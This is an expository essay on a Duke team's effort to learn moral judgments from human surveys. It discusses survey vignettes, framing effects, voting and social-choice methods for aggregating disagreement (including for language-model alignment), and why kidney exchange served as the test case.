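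Sinnott-Armstrong had already helped to turn this theory into survey material. In 2015 he and three colleagues published the moral foundations vignettes, a set of 132 one-sentence scenes. Most show someone violating one of the foundations, and the rest show behaviour that is merely odd, such as drinking a cup of coffee with a spoon. In one scene, which Conitzer and colleagues put in their 2017 slides, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague for snoring during her talk. The respondent rates how wrong this is on a five-point scale:

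1. Not at all wrong
2. Slightly wrong
3. Somewhat wrong
4. Very wrong
5. Extremely wrong

About 30 people rated each scene for the original study on a similar scale from 0 to 4. The stapler scene averaged 3.0, or "very wrong", and 78% of its raters gave harm or a lack of care as the main reason. Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues kept a scene only if at least 60% of raters chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any one of the others.

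This selection makes the vignettes useful for studying one foundation at a time, but it limits their value as training data. A classifier trained on them could learn how bad people think disloyalty is, but not how people judge cases where loyalty to a friend requires cheating a stranger, because the set leaves out such conflicts. *‘It’s not just immoral!’*, a psychological study that reuses or adapts many of the vignettes, notes that a single immoral act can violate several foundations.

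### Features that work in more than one domain

In a single domain, many of the features are fairly obvious. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car would need the expected number of deaths from each action and who was at fault. A kidney programme would need the chance that a patient's body will reject the kidney and how urgently the patient needs it. But the chance of rejection is useless to a car, so the team wanted abstract features such as harm and fairness.

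Someone has to determine how much harm or unfairness each case involves. A hospital can look up a patient's age, but the classifier was supposed to answer questions like whether it is unfair to prefer a younger patient. If a person has to fill in the "unfair" column first, that person has already made much of the moral judgment. Features specific to one domain largely avoid this problem, but they don't provide the general method the team wanted.

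The group doesn't seem to have found a way around this. It apparently never published a set of features designed for use across domains, or a classifier trained on one domain and tested on another. The vignettes come closest to such a feature set, but they predate the 2017 plan and were designed for psychologists and neuroscientists.

The three founders' 2024 book for Penguin describes a later version of the procedure. Researchers ask lay people which features matter, refine and add to the answers, and confirm the resulting list. They then write scenarios in which the features conflict and ask which act is wrong. These scenarios include the conflicts that the vignettes lack, but the list now starts from a survey instead of a general theory. The book's worked example is kidney allocation, so the features in it are facts about patients.

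Other psychologists have collected abstract features for many everyday situations. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* uses 150 short stories on themes such as lying, temptation and compassion. In the Iranian part, 25 adults in Tehran rated the stories on 13 dimensions, including harm, benefit to oneself, benefit to others, premeditation, illegality and moral appropriateness. If we treat moral appropriateness as the label and the other ratings as features, the ratings form a table close to the one proposed in the 2017 plan. However, people supplied all the values, so a machine could use a new story only if people rated it or another program predicted their ratings.

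### Degrees, probabilities and readable rules

Throwing a stapler and committing murder would get the same yes-or-no label, since both are wrong. Conitzer and colleagues therefore mention two other outputs, which researchers could also combine. One is a degree of wrongness, which a regression (a method for predicting a number from features) could predict after being trained on ratings such as those for the vignettes. The other is the probability that the act is wrong.

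The five cases above can supply such a probability. Three of them lack the affected person's agreement, and respondents called two of those three wrong, so the simplest estimate for a new case of this kind is 2/3. A Bayesian method starts with a prior belief and updates it with the data. If it starts by treating every probability as equally likely, its estimate is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. Respondents called neither of the two cases with agreement wrong, so the simplest estimate for a new case with agreement is 0, while the Bayesian estimate is (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%. The Bayesian estimate is more sensible because two examples are too few to justify certainty.

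How wrong people judge an act to be can vary independently of how likely they are to call it wrong. Almost everyone may agree that a small lie is slightly wrong, while people disagree about whether abortion is gravely wrong or not wrong at all. An average rating can hide this difference, because a group in which everyone answers 3 has the same average as one in which half answer 1 and half answer 5. The 60% figure estimates how likely a respondent is to call the act wrong. Treating it as the probability that the act *is* wrong requires an assumption about how reliable respondents are.

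The team also wanted the classifier to be interpretable, meaning that people can understand how it reaches its verdicts. Conitzer and colleagues say this matters because ethics often requires an agent to do the right thing and also explain why it is right.

The small decision tree in the slides by Conitzer and colleagues shows another benefit, which is that a reader can spot strange rules. The data are eight people, each described by six yes-or-no features and labelled "yes" or "no". The tree matches all eight labels using only three of the features. But among people who aren't criminals, it gives those with an address a "yes" only if they also have an income, while it gives those without an address a "yes" regardless of income.

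A simpler rule, which gives a "yes" to everyone who has an income and isn't a criminal, also matches all eight labels. The two rules disagree about a law-abiding person with neither an address nor an income. We can't tell from the data which verdict is better, but a person who can read both rules can see that there is a choice to make. If the model were too complex to read, people might not notice the choice until it affected someone.

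A readable rule can still be a bad one. "Wrong because she didn't agree" is a recognisable moral reason, while "no because he has no address" may be just as clear but unjust. Interpretability helps people find such problems, but they still have to judge the reasons themselves.

### Can a system trained on people be better than people?

Conitzer and colleagues discuss the objection, which they credit to Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi, that a system that learns morality from human judgments can at best reach the human level.

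Their main reply is that combining many people's views can give a better result than any one person's view, because individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose eleven people judge a case, and each independently has a 30% chance of getting it wrong. The majority will be wrong only about 8% of the time.

This works only if the mistakes are mostly independent. Suppose instead that all eleven share a prejudice that gives each of them a 60% chance of getting the case wrong. The majority will be wrong about 75% of the time, and with 101 such people this rises to about 98%.

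Conitzer uses a model in which there is one "correct" concept (the quotation marks are Conitzer's) and each person judges by a noisy version of it. If the noise has no overall direction, a learning algorithm can recover the concept from enough labels. If most people share a bias, the algorithm would instead learn the biased concept and treat the judgments of the few unbiased people as errors. In a society where most people accepted slavery, for example, it would discount the abolitionists' labels.

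The founders' book for Penguin includes a step that corrects the answers for bias, ignorance and inconsistency. Researchers can reduce ignorance by giving respondents the facts, and they can look for inconsistency in the answers themselves. Bias is harder to correct because researchers need a view about whether age should count before they can call it a bias when people favour the young over the old, and they can't get that view from the survey answers.

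The team's other reply is that machine learning may find general principles that people hadn't noticed, which could then improve their intuitions. MedEthEx, a medical advice program from 2006, offers some support for this. It learned from four cases in which a patient refused a recommended treatment and on which its developers took ethicists to agree. The rule it learned was that a health worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. This rule gave the accepted answer in the other 14 possible cases, and the program's developers knew of nobody who had stated it before.

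But they also acknowledged that the rule was already implicit in the ethicists' judgments, so MedEthEx usefully made explicit what these experts already thought but didn't go beyond it. The replies show that a trained system could be more consistent than the people it learned from, and better than most of them where their mistakes differ, but not that it could correct a mistake nearly everyone makes. Conitzer and colleagues added that moral AI was still in its infancy, so even reaching the human level would be a great accomplishment.

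### From what people judge to what is right

A related objection applies even if the classifier predicts people's judgments perfectly. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. The fact that 90% of people call an act wrong doesn't show that it is wrong unless we add a premise, for example that people's considered judgments are a good guide to morality. That premise is a moral claim, or at least a claim about morality, and no number of labels can establish it.

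Gert similarly holds that a moral theory should first describe the morality that people share and then try to justify it by showing that all rational people would endorse it under suitable conditions. The Duke procedure could help with the description, but it has no step for the justification.

One reply is that moral philosophers also rely on intuitions about cases such as Transplant. If these intuitions are evidence in philosophy, so is a large and careful collection of them. This is a good reply to someone who thinks surveys are irrelevant to ethics. But philosophers also argue about which intuitions to trust, as the consequentialists who accept the operation do, while a classifier weights every label equally unless someone programs it differently.

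The team could also make a weaker claim. Conitzer and colleagues write that a successful system doesn't necessarily have to give one true answer where people disagree. It may be enough to know how much various groups value different factors, and then to choose whose values to use or how to combine them. On this view, the system describes people's values, and acting on them needs a separate justification, such as the idea that a public service should reflect the public's values. A hospital could reasonably take this position, but the team could then no longer claim that the machine has learned right and wrong.

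### When the wording changes the verdict

People can judge the same case differently when its description changes. Conitzer and colleagues note that behavioural researchers have found such framing effects in many kinds of decisions, and that even the order in which people see a set of dilemmas can matter. They think moral judgments are surely affected in the same way.

How a system should handle framing effects depends on its purpose. It has to copy them to predict accurately what people will say, but it might need to avoid them to make coherent moral judgments, since the same act shouldn't be right in one wording and wrong in another. The team did not choose between these aims in 2017.

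If cases are described by features, a classifier must give the same verdict to any two descriptions with the same feature values. Its verdicts can still depend on how the survey was worded, because the people who supplied the labels read a particular wording. Suppose 60% of them call an act wrong when the survey describes it as "letting two patients die", and 40% when the survey describes it as "saving the other three". A classifier trained only on answers to the first wording will give the verdict "wrong", and one trained only on answers to the second will give "not wrong".

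Researchers can reduce this by varying the wording and order at random. In this example, if equal numbers of people saw each wording, the answers would split evenly. The split would show that the verdict was unstable, but not which wording brought out the better judgment. The researchers could ask respondents to compare the two descriptions and think again, but the system would then learn from their reconsidered verdicts instead of their first reactions.

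## Whose judgments should count when people disagree?

Suppose 60 of 100 people think a patient's heavy drinking should count against her when a hospital allocates a kidney, and the other 40 think it shouldn't. In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues described three options for the designer of a moral AI system. The designer can adopt the values of one person or group, let models of many people's values vote on each decision, or use only the values that everyone shares.

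A hospital that adopts its ethics committee's values will always get an answer, but it has to justify choosing that committee, and nobody else has a say. Using only shared values avoids this problem but gives no answer about drinking. It also settles fewer questions as more people take part. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of rejecting a view, whether from conviction or by mistake. A hundred people would then all accept it only 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never. Researchers who built on the 2017 paper mainly developed the voting option.

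### A vote by 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for driverless cars. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors decide which of two groups a car with failed brakes should kill. It had collected 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The method has four steps:

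1. Ask each voter to choose between pairs of outcomes. In the Moral Machine data, 23 features describe an outcome, such as how many elderly men or female doctors would die and whether they were crossing legally.
2. Learn how much weight each voter gives to each feature. Multiplying the features by these weights and adding up gives that voter's score for any outcome.
3. Average all the voters' weights to get a single summary model.
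4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to work out how people would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

The models allow for some inconsistency in a voter's choices. If her scores for options x and z are s(x) and s(z), the probability that she chooses x is Φ(s(x) − s(z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. She chooses x half the time if the scores are equal, 84% of the time if x is ahead by 1, and almost always if x is ahead by 3.

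Averaging saves time, which matters because a car about to crash can't run 1.3 million models. To see how much accuracy is lost, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices in 3,000 test dilemmas with the results of a vote using rankings sampled from the individual models. The two methods chose the same option 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten.

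This test doesn't show how well the models match real people, since both methods rely on the same models. Fourteen answers are very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, models trained on 30 answers per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for models trained on 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may not be enough and point to later work that improved the predictions by pooling information across voters.

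They also proved that the choice of voting rule in the last step hardly matters. The summary model can be read as a crowd of imaginary voters whose scores vary randomly around the same averages. If x has a higher average than z, any ranking with x above z is at least as common in this crowd as the same ranking with x and z swapped. The option with the highest average therefore wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

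But the rules agree only because averaging has removed the disagreement between groups. Suppose the scores of 60 voters put option A ahead by 1, and the scores of 40 voters put option B ahead by 3. On average B is ahead by 0.6, so the car chooses B. In the fuller vote A would narrowly win, with 50.5%, and if each person voted for the option she preferred, A would win 60 to 40. The 40 voters get their way because their scores for the two options are further apart, which in this model means only that they answer more consistently, not necessarily that they care more.

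### Virtual democracy

If there are fewer voters and more time, the system can keep a model of each voter and combine the votes that the models predict. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that delivers donated food. The system recommends which of hundreds of organisations should receive each donation. The voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each compared about 100 pairs of organisations, described by seven features such as their distance from the donor and when they last received food. The resulting models predict about 90% of such comparisons correctly. For each new donation, the system uses the models to predict every voter's ranking and then combines the rankings.

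The rankings still differ from voter to voter, so the voting rule matters again. Kahng and colleagues looked for a rule that would usually give the same result with the predicted rankings as with the voters' true ones, and proved that the Borda count does. With 20 organisations, the Borda count gives 19 points to a voter's first choice, 18 to her second and so on, down to 0 for her last. If two organisations' average scores are far enough apart, prediction errors are very unlikely to reverse their order, and the risk falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

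Kahng and colleagues also proved that a large family of other rules lacks this property. These rules compare the organisations two at a time and follow the majority whenever the majorities form a consistent order. Suppose 55 voters rank a food pantry first and a shelter second, while 45 rank the shelter first and the pantry last. The pantry beats the shelter by 55 to 45. Prediction errors mostly swap organisations that are close together in a ranking, so they are much more likely to reverse the pantry and the shelter for the 55 voters than for the 45. If the models swap the top two for 11 of the 55, the pantry loses by 44 to 56.

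The Borda count would give the shelter 1,845 points and the pantry 1,045, and the 11 errors would barely change this. But the shelter would also win without any errors, even though most voters prefer the pantry. The theorem shows that errors rarely change the Borda count's answer, but not that the answer is fair. One defence of the answer is that 45 voters rank the pantry last, while everyone ranks the shelter first or second.

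### Forest, trash and gasoline

Conitzer was meanwhile working with other computer scientists on a related problem that his slides call "societal tradeoffs". A government might want to know how many gallons of gasoline are as bad for society as one bag of trash. If three voters answer 2, 4 and 10, it could take the median, which is 4. The voter who answered 10 could raise the average by saying 1,000 instead, but not the median. With the median, nobody gains by lying if each voter prefers results closer to her own number.

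With three activities, however, the medians can contradict each other. Conitzer's example has these answers:

| | Bags of trash as bad as clearing 1 m² of forest | Gallons of gasoline as bad as clearing 1 m² of forest | Gallons of gasoline as bad as 1 bag of trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 600 | 3 |
| Median | 200 | 300 | 2 |

Each voter is consistent. For voter 1, a square metre of forest is worth 100 bags and each bag is worth 2 gallons, so a square metre is worth 200 gallons. But the medians are inconsistent. They put a square metre at 200 bags and a bag at 2 gallons, which makes 400 gallons, while the median for a square metre measured directly in gallons is 300.

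An obvious solution is to choose the consistent set of numbers closest to the votes, meaning the set with the smallest total difference from all the voters' numbers. Here that is 200, 300 and 1.5, with a total of 602.5. The rule changes the last number because the differences in that column are tiny compared with those in the other two, so changing it adds almost nothing to the total.

That is an accident of the units. If the voters measure forest in square centimetres, all their forest numbers shrink by a factor of 10,000, and the last column suddenly matters most. Reversing the forest questions, by asking how many square metres are as bad as one bag or one gallon, has a similar effect. Converted back to the original units, the rule's answers are:

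| How the voters state their views on forest | Bags per m² | Gallons per m² | Gallons per bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per square metre | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Per square centimetre | 150 | 300 | 2 |
| In reverse, as square metres per bag or gallon | 200 | 400 | 2 |

The voters' opinions are the same in all three rows. Conitzer avoids the problem by measuring the difference between the logarithms of the numbers, so that only ratios matter and the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 1,000 to 2,000. A change of units multiplies every number in a column by the same factor, which doesn't change the ratios, and reversing a question only inverts each ratio. Conitzer reports a theorem that, under a minor technical condition, the logarithm is the only choice within a broad family of such rules that makes the result independent of units.

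The slides give 200, 400 and 2 as the logarithmic rule's answer. The total distance for these numbers is ln 3 + ln 4 + ln 3, or ln 36. But 200, 300 and 1.5 has the same total, and so does 150, 300 and 2. The medians are inconsistent by a factor of 4/3, and correcting any one of them by this factor gives the same total distance as spreading the correction over all three. The logarithmic rule therefore treats all three rows of the second table as equally good, along with many sets of numbers in between. A government using it would need another reason to decide whether a square metre of forest is worth 300 gallons or 400.

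The slides contain another paradox that affects any system built on morally relevant features. Suppose an activity causes one unit of global warming and one unit of energy dependence. One voter rates these harms 2 and 1, another rates them 1 and 2, and a third rates them 1 and 1. The voters' totals are 3, 3 and 2, so the median total is 3. But the median rating for each harm is 1, which gives a total of 2. The result therefore depends on whether the designer combines people's ratings of each feature or their overall verdicts. Averages don't have this problem, since the average total equals the sum of the average ratings, but they let a single voter shift the result by exaggerating.

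### Is disagreement noise?

A designer also has to decide how many people to ask and how many questions to ask each one. Zhang and Conitzer (2019) study this in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments* using "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a theory of how many examples an algorithm needs to be very likely to find a nearly correct rule. In their model, there is one correct rule, and each person judges by a noisy version of it. Each person labels a random sample of cases, and the algorithm has to recover the correct rule from these labels with probability at least 1 − δ.

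In Zhang and Conitzer's example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each judge three cases described by three yes-or-no features. Under each candidate rule, the answer is "yes" if a case has all the features on some list. The rule that contradicts the fewest answers is the one under which only the first feature matters. But if we first take the majority answer for each distinct case and then look for a rule that fits those answers, four rules tie. Zhang and Conitzer use their statistical model to decide which method is better.

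Their main theorem is that the rule contradicting the fewest answers is very likely to be the correct one if the numbers of people and answers are large enough. Up to constant factors, it is sufficient to have:

people: ln(|C|/δ) × β²/α²

answers in total: ln(|C|/δ) / α²

Here |C| is the number of candidate rules, and the distance between two rules is how often they disagree about a random case. α is how much closer people's versions are, on average, to the correct rule than to any other rule, and β measures how much their distances from a given rule vary. Because of the logarithm, even a huge number of candidate rules isn't a serious problem. Noise matters more, since halving α quadruples the required number of answers.

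With enough people, a single answer from each is therefore sufficient. But asking more questions can't always make up for having too few people. Zhang and Conitzer prove this for rules that give each of *n* features a weight of +1 or −1, where each weight in a person's rule has a chance η of being replaced at random. Even an algorithm given everyone's exact personal rule would need a number of people proportional to ln(n/δ)/(1 − η)².

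In this setting, their best method needs roughly *n* ln *n* answers to guarantee success. Taking a vote among models of individuals needs roughly *n* to the power 3.5, because the algorithm has to learn each person's rule first. So if there is one correct rule, finding it by this kind of vote may take many more answers than necessary.

The theorem needs α to be positive, so it doesn't hold when a bias is widely shared. The model also doesn't account for people who disagree because their values differ. If 60% of people follow a rule that counts drinking and 40% follow one that doesn't, the algorithm will find the majority's rule and treat the minority's disagreement as error. More data will increase the statistical confidence in the majority's rule.

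Zhang and Conitzer leave open whether there is a correct moral rule, and suggest that one could treat it as a "useful fiction". The mathematics holds either way, but if the correct rule is a fiction, the theorem only gives a way to find the single rule that best fits the population.

Robinson (2023) explains in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* why it is hard to choose between these views. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no fact to discover, so they need a compromise. If Emma thinks that she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred disagrees, they may both want the holiday equally, and both want to take it only if that is morally acceptable. Their disagreement isn't a clash of preferences, but it also differs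 from the one about the cinema, because people often can't agree on what counts as evidence in moral questions.

Robinson classifies Zhang and Conitzer's method as one that treats disagreement as evidence, and Noothigattu and colleagues' method as a compromise. The two approaches can recommend different actions. A system that treats disagreement as evidence might estimate a 50% chance that Emma is right. If keeping the money would be very wrong in that case, and giving it away needlessly would be only slightly bad, the system could recommend giving it away, whereas a simple vote would be tied.

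Robinson suggests choosing the approach with the least *moral risk*, meaning the chance of acting wrongly and how bad that would be. This standard is reasonable, but people also disagree about the moral judgments needed to apply it, and Robinson accepts that it doesn't clearly favour either approach.

### Minorities, electorates and voting rules

A common objection to all these systems is that majorities can override minorities, a worry reflected in the title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Averaging gives a minority some influence, but often less than its share. Suppose 75% of voters care only about how many years of life a patient would gain, and 25% care only about how long she has waited, with both features measured from 0 to 1. When the two groups disagree about a pair of patients, the minority would always lose a simple majority vote. Averaging gives the features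 weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the minority gets its way only if the difference in waiting time is more than three times the difference in years gained. If all differences between 0 and 1 are equally common, this happens in one dispute out of six, although the minority makes up a quarter of the voters.

One solution is a rule that gives minorities their share, such as a lottery that follows the minority's view in a quarter of disputes. But two patients in the same situation may then be treated differently by chance. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest applying ethical and legal principles first and using the vote only where these give no answer. Such principles could protect a minority's basic rights, but people would have to agree on them before the system could use them.

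Another objection is that deciding who can vote is itself a moral decision. The Moral Machine's voters were people who chose to visit its website, and according to Zhang and Conitzer, its creators openly put going viral ahead of their other objectives. An open website may also let people vote several times. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) identifies both repeat voting and lying about one's preferences as things to guard against.

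The food-donation system handles this better, because its voters know the work and are affected by the results. They also decided how much weight each group of stakeholders should have. But somebody had to choose the groups first, and the people who eat the food are represented only by the organisations that serve them. Young children and animals can't vote, so other people would have to represent them.

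The choice of voting rule also needs a justification. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate this with 23 voters who rank three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

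Each of the three options wins under a different voting rule. C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majority for each pair of options. These majorities form a cycle, since A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Dropping the narrowest majority, A's win over B, leaves B in first place.

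No rule for combining people's rankings is ideal. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule can't meet four reasonable requirements unless one voter dictates the result: it should handle any set of rankings, produce a consistent ranking of its own, follow unanimous preferences, and rank A against B using only people's preferences between those two. Robinson quotes the researcher Seth Baum's conclusion that there "is no single aggregate ethical view of society".

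The best reply is that a designer can choose a rule for a stated purpose, as Kahng and colleagues did when they chose the Borda count for its resistance to prediction errors. The designer then has to defend that purpose, but refusing to choose a rule wouldn't make the system neutral, because somebody's values would still determine what it does.

Researchers now apply these ideas to language models. Conitzer and colleagues point out in their 2024 position paper that companies train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and so already combine conflicting judgments, though opaquely. They argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies, but they leave most of these decisions to future research. Halpern, Micha and colleagues survey the work since then in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*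 (2026). They note that the standard training method treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgment, much as Zhang and Conitzer's model does. They add that, with complete data and no limits on the scores it can assign, the method ranks answers the same way as the Borda count. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate.

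## Why give moral decisions to a machine, and why start with kidneys?

The Duke team discussed five main cases in its 2017 paper. They illustrate different points, and the team collected data on only two of them:

| Case | Point it illustrates | Data from the Duke team |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car that can't avoid a crash | Machines face moral dilemmas as they become more autonomous | No judgments about whom to hit |
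| Kidney exchange | Programs already make life-or-death decisions | Surveys about which patients should come first |
| Killing a healthy patient for his organs | Counting survivors can give verdicts most people reject | None |
| The trust game | What one person owes another can depend on the past | Players' choices and their moral ratings |
| The runaway train | A game tree can't separate doing harm from allowing it | None |

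In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing living donors are incompatible with them. If one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, and another has type B and a donor of type A, each donor can give to the other patient.

In *Moral Artificial Intelligence and the Societal Tradeoffs Problem*, Conitzer (2017) asked how far a self-driving car should put its passengers' safety ahead of other people's, and how far a kidney exchange should consider a patient's age. Each answer is a weight, which helps explain why the team hoped to use one method for both. But the survey data about cars came from MIT's Moral Machine. The Duke group surveyed people about kidneys. According to Duke Bass Connections, it also had online participants play the trust game and then rate how wrong their own and their partners' actions were.

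The team also tried to learn from more varied cases. Kumar reports that by September 2016 it had tested several algorithms on ratings of the moral foundations vignettes, the one-sentence scenes that include the thrown stapler. The algorithms were recommender systems, like those on film websites, which predict a person's rating of an item from her other ratings and those of similar people. The best one predicted the exact rating on the five-point scale 55% of the time. The team compared this with 20% for random guessing, which is a weak baseline because always guessing the most common rating would also beat 20% unless all five ratings were equally common.

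Kidneys remained the group's standard example. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) still used them in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* to study how people explain their moral judgments.

### Seven reasons and their risks

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, give three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. It may be too urgent for a person, too minor to be worth a person's time, or too closely tied to a calculation that people can't do. Conitzer expanded this list to seven reasons in 2023 and discussed the risks of each:

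| Reason | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A car has to brake hard or swerve around an accident | No limit on the harm, because nobody can review the decision |
| Scale | A website decides millions of times whether to show someone a sensitive advertisement | Limited, if people regularly review a sample |
| Complex optimisation | A kidney exchange looks for the best way to match patients and donors | Limited, because people can compare the program's plan with their own |
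| Better world models | A system predicts the effects of a new drug better than people can | Higher, if people can't understand the system's reasons well enough to check them |
| Transparency of process | A hospital allocates a scarce treatment by a fixed policy, using a program nobody can bribe | Overruling the program can bring back bias, but a ban on overruling it makes mistakes more dangerous |
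| Poor human judgment | An email program holds back a drunken message until morning | Higher when nobody can review the decision in time |
| Cost | A health hotline decides which callers can speak to a person | Limited, if people regularly review the decisions |

Conitzer thinks the list should be useful even to someone who opposes every example on it, because the reason for automating a decision often shows what could go wrong. He doesn't argue that the benefits outweigh the risks in any of them. The main question is usually whether people can check what the system does. When the reason for automating is transparency, checking can undo the benefit, so Conitzer suggests letting people overrule the system only by a large majority.

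The argument for automating the car's decision is that a passenger who hasn't been watching the road can't take control one second before a crash. Kidney exchanges match people in batches, which leaves time to deliberate, so automating their decisions needs a different argument.

### A search too large for a committee

One argument for giving moral decisions to a machine comes from complex optimisation. Conitzer points out that the number of reasonable plans generally grows exponentially. A program that lists plans for a committee to choose from therefore has to leave out nearly all of them, and if it uses no moral criteria, it can't ensure that the list includes a good one.

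Suppose an exchange contains three patient-donor pairs, and the first can swap with either the second or the third. Both plans give two transplants and leave one patient without a kidney. With 20 such groups, or 60 pairs, there are 2²⁰ plans, more than a million, and every one gives 40 transplants. If the computer showed the committee ten of them at random, the chance of including any of the best 1% by the committee's own standards would be only about 10%.

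In this example, the committee could consider each group separately and make 20 easy choices. In a real exchange, the possible swaps overlap, so choosing one can rule out others. The program has to take moral priorities into account while it searches.

The program doesn't have to work out those priorities, however. A committee could decide in advance that younger patients count twice as much as older ones, and the program could find the best plan on that basis. Conitzer accepts this in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?*, explaining that a kidney is only "zeros and ones" to the algorithm, so people have to make the value judgments and state them precisely.

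The argument from speed has the same limit, since engineers can choose a car's priorities before anyone drives it. Both arguments show that people can't make the decision at the last moment, but not that a machine should learn morality from surveys. The case for surveys depends on a separate complaint by Freedman and colleagues that committees often set a kidney exchange's weights in an opaque and ad hoc way.

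Sinnott-Armstrong gave the Templeton World Charity Foundation another reason, closer to the sixth on Conitzer's list. He imagines a busy hospital committee with ten cases to decide in an hour. A program predicts what the committee would decide if it avoided ignorance, confusion and bias, and the committee spends the hour on the two cases where it disagrees with the program.

This argument for an adviser fits a hospital that has one kidney and several patients on a waiting list, where the committee can look at every option. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) also uses kidney allocation as a test case for reducing these human errors. Conitzer says in the same set of interviews that the team was looking at exchanges more than at the waiting list. The argument for using a machine in exchanges is different, because a large exchange can't do without the search, whereas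 a committee could do without the adviser.

### What made kidneys convenient

Sinnott-Armstrong told the foundation that the team picked kidney exchange because it was "relatively simple". An exchange already has the relevant facts about each patient on record, whereas a self-driving car must detect from a camera or radar whether it is about to hit a child or an elderly person. Schaich Borg added that a limited group runs an exchange in a fairly constrained setting, which made it easier to imagine how they would use the system.

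Kidney exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands already used matching algorithms developed by AI researchers, and most exchanges gave some transplants more weight than others. The team could therefore study new priorities by changing the weights in an existing kind of program.

The survey could also be small, because three features with two values each give eight kinds of patient and only 28 possible pairs to compare. The main result of a matching, the number of transplants, is easy to count, so researchers can use simulations to see whether a change in priorities would reduce it.

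The public had no firm view about who should make these decisions. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018), Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 296 people in three surveys whether humans or computers should decide in 18 kinds of situation. For kidney exchange, the average answer was near the midpoint, and few respondents had heard much about either humans or computers making these decisions.

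In two further experiments, with 177 people in all, reading a short article about kidney exchange moved the average answer about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. The article had an effect even when it gave no evidence about computers' performance. The researchers also asked participants twice about other situations, and those answers changed much less, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the shift.

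A third experiment showed that this support was fragile. When Kramer and colleagues asked people to imagine learning that exchanges already used computers, the average response moved 0.78 points towards computers. When the researchers added that there wasn't enough data to tell whether computers did better, the average moved 0.29 points towards humans. In the earlier surveys, whether a human could override the computer made no significant difference. That is surprising because much of Conitzer's analysis of risk depends on human review.

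Schaich Borg expected the techniques developed for kidneys to carry over easily to driverless cars, but she also said that the team's AI didn't yet generalise well. Decisions about driverless cars also lack most of the features that made kidneys convenient. Success with kidneys would therefore be weak evidence that the same method could work for cars.

### What ranking patients leaves out

The researchers had said in their grant that they would include rights, roles, promises, motives and intentions. These hardly arise when people choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Usually nobody has promised the kidney to either patient, and nobody wants to harm the one who misses out. The two options are also the same kind of act, unlike the surgeon's options in the Transplant case.

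Answers to such questions can't show how much weight people give to a promise, or when they think it is wrong to kill one person to save several. They can show whether people hold a patient's past drinking against her. That judgment does concern the past, but it is about what she deserves or is responsible for, not what anyone owes her.

Kidney exchange itself raises a problem of trust. Once a patient has received a kidney, the donor who came forward for him could refuse to give hers, much as player 2 can keep the money in the trust game. Freedman and colleagues explain that exchanges prevent this by performing all the operations in a cycle of swaps at the same time, so nobody has to rely on the donor's sense of obligation.

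Sometimes the exchange owes a patient something. US policy already considered whether a patient had previously donated an organ. A report that Freedman and colleagues cite proposed also considering whether a patient's donor had given a kidney in an exchange that then failed to provide one in return. The 2015 plan was about this kind of debt. But the team set aside features the US algorithm already used and compared patients only on age, drinking and general health. Its questions therefore left out some of the most relevant moral reasons, even within kidney exchange.

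### Should a machine have a moral role at all?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject the usual arguments for building machines that do their own moral reasoning. They distinguish between working in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only informs the operator, who makes the decision. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home has to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

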